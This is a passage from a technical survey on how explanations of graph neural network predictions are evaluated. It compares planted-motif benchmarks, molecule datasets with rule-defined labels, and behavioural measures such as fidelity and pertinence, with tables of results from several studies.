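| Remove the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Swap in the rest of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

No established test in the table was reliable on all four datasets, though some worked very well on particular ones. The last row is the paper's own proposal, the Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the original graph $G$, and looks for the largest change in the model's output:

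$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

In the coloured-node example, one such graph leaves out the five red nodes and keeps everything else. Blue nodes then outnumber red ones, so the prediction changes and the test rejects the green node as an explanation.

The experiment tried only 50 graphs for each explanation because there are too many possible graphs to try them all. The test can also reject a faithful explanation if the model performs poorly on an unfamiliar graph, and it doesn't penalise irrelevant edges. On the sentence data, a normally trained GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation and was never rejected.

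Misleading explanations also appeared in a model that had not been deliberately trained to produce them. SMGNN, a self-explaining model, classified 87% of digit images correctly, but its explanations highlighted background pixels. They had a ROC AUC of 0.43 against the pixels of the digit, and the new behavioural test rejected 99.5% of them. GSAT's explanations had a ROC AUC of 0.83 on the same task, and the test rejected 2.4% of them. Both measures therefore ranked GSAT's explanations above SMGNN's on this task.

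An explanation can be very close to the one people expect and still leave out features the model relies on. Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give such explanations, which would score highly on a planted-motif test. This matters most for self-explaining models, because their developers can train the explanation directly. An explainer applied to a finished model doesn't have that control.

### Different winners on real graphs

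Amara and colleagues compared explainers on artificial graphs and on ten real datasets, including citation networks, Facebook pages and Wikipedia articles. The winners were different:

| Data | Measure | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Five artificial datasets | Overlap with the motif, and fidelity | PageRank |
| Ten real datasets | Fidelity | Saliency |
| eBay transactions | Fidelity | GNNExplainer |

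Saliency performed best on the ten real datasets but had one of the lowest motif scores on every artificial dataset, so a researcher who chose an explainer by its motif score would have rejected it.

The change of measure doesn't explain the reversal, since PageRank also had the best fidelity on the artificial graphs. PageRank never uses the model, so high fidelity, like a high motif score, doesn't prove that an explainer uses it.

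Node features are a more likely cause. Saliency measures how the output responds to each node's features, which are usually the same for every node in the artificial graphs but carry information about the label in the real graphs. A planted-motif test without informative features is therefore weak evidence of how well a method such as saliency will do when features matter.

The eBay graph had 289,000 nodes, and the task was to explain why the model had flagged certain transactions as fraudulent. Amara and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's success to the separate importance scores it learns for edges and features, both of which matter for detecting fraud.

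They also found that scores depended on whether the predictions were correct. On five real datasets, explainers generally did worse on wrong predictions, and only saliency still explained the model well. Many planted-motif tests use only correct predictions, so they can't detect this difference.

### Molecules with known answers

Real molecules are a compromise, because some of their labels depend on known groups of atoms. But those groups may explain only a small part of the data. Tan and colleagues examined 4,337 molecules from the Mutag dataset, where the accepted motif is a benzene ring attached to a nitrogen–oxygen group. Only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules contained it, and so did 83 of the non-mutagenic ones. They had to discard nearly half of the molecules to get a dataset in which the motif determined the label.

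Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, avoid this problem by defining the labels themselves. They selected 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and created seven tasks:

- Three tasks ask whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen.
- Two ask whether it contains an indole (a pair of fused rings) or one of a list of structures that often cause false positives in drug screening.
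- Two ask whether it has more than four rings or a ring with more than six atoms.

The molecules are real, but the labels follow exact rules, so the correct atoms and bonds are known for each task.

The dataset also has a score for molecules without the motif, which most planted-motif tests leave out. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom should stand out as the reason for the answer "no boron". An explanation passes if none of its importance scores is an outlier, meaning that every score $s$ satisfies

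$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

This rule catches small false alarms but misses large ones. Suppose an explainer scores each atom in a 35-atom molecule as 0 or 1. If six atoms score 1, both percentiles are 0, so those six count as outliers and the explanation fails. If ten atoms score 1, $Q_3$ is 1, so nothing counts as an outlier and the explanation passes. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would nearly always pass too, so the rule is useful only alongside a score for molecules that do contain the motif.

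Proszewska and colleagues focused on a GIN, whose F1 score was above 98% on five tasks and about 93% on the other two. These are some of its explanation results, averaged over the tasks, with ROC AUCs for molecules that contain a motif and pass rates for those that don't.

| Explainer | Atoms, ROC AUC | Atoms, pass rate | Bonds, ROC AUC | Bonds, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
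| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that ignores negative signals, was best at finding motifs but often highlighted parts of molecules that had no motif. GNNExplainer did this less often, but it found motifs only about as well as guessing would. A test that used only molecules with a motif would not have shown this trade-off.

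GNNExplainer's ROC AUC of 0.52 for bonds is also far below its scores on BA-Shapes in the tests by Himmelhuber and colleagues. An explainer can therefore do well on house motifs and still do poorly on molecules, though the models and tasks differ too much to identify the cause of the gap.

Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that exact rules don't guarantee that the model uses the intended atoms. The problem is probably smallest for single atoms such as boron, where the GIN was almost perfect, and larger for the two tasks where its F1 was about 93%.

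Fontanesi and colleagues built the OpenGraphXAI collection by finding motifs in existing data instead of choosing them in advance. They used the Weisfeiler–Leman colouring described earlier to search real molecules for substructures that distinguish one class from another. These substructures serve as the ground truth, and a sufficiently powerful GNN can learn them because it can make the same distinctions as the colouring.

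The collection contains 15 ready-made datasets, and its code can generate more than 2,000 others. Researchers can use them to check whether a ranking of explainers holds across many datasets, since a ranking based on only a few could be due to chance.

But a model that can learn a substructure may not rely on it. Chemical groups often occur together, so several substructures may predict the same label, and the model may use one while the ground truth marks another.

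### The case for dropping planted answers

Nerini and colleagues, in *Measuring What Matters*, argue for abandoning planted answers and judging explanations only by the model's behaviour. A bank that uses a GNN to detect fraud has no list of correct explanations, and its model may have learned patterns that no expert expected. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations and four measures:

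- Stability is how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs repeatedly on the same input.
- Effective compactness is how many of the top-ranked edges or features the evaluator has to change before the prediction changes.
- Pertinence is how often changing the top-ranked items lowers the model's output more than changing items in a random order.
- Time is how long the explainer takes.

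They report that explainers were generally stable, but that several widely used ones had very low pertinence, meaning they repeatedly gave similar answers that were little better than random ones. A motif score alone wouldn't reveal this problem on a bank's own data. No explainer was best on every measure.

Their approach has a clear advantage in choosing an explainer for a particular model, because it tests that model on the data it will process. It also covers tasks that planted-motif tests rarely include, such as predicting a number or classifying an edge.

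The argument for keeping known answers is that nobody can tell whether the behavioural measures work without them. Tan and colleagues used known motifs to check their fidelity scores. Azzolin and colleagues had to train models to give false explanations before they could show that popular tests accept them. On ordinary models, the results of the same tests would have looked reasonable.

Pertinence can fail in a similar way. For edges, Nerini and colleagues define it as the average of

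$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C_{\mathrm{del}}(k) < C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)\big]$$

over several random orders. $C_{\mathrm{del}}(k)$ is the model's output after removing the top $k$ edges, $C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)$ is its output after removing $k$ edges in a random order, and $K$ is the effective compactness.

In the edge-counting network, removing any edge lowers the total by exactly 2, so the outputs are the same whatever order the edges are removed in. Because no order ever gives a lower output than another, pertinence is zero for every explanation, including the correct one, which gives all thirteen edges equal importance. An evaluator who required a minimum pertinence would reject the correct explanation, and could recognise the mistake only by knowing the network's rule.

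White-box models and models trained to give false explanations are more reliable than planted motifs for checking a behavioural measure, because with them the experimenter knows something about the model itself and not just about the data.
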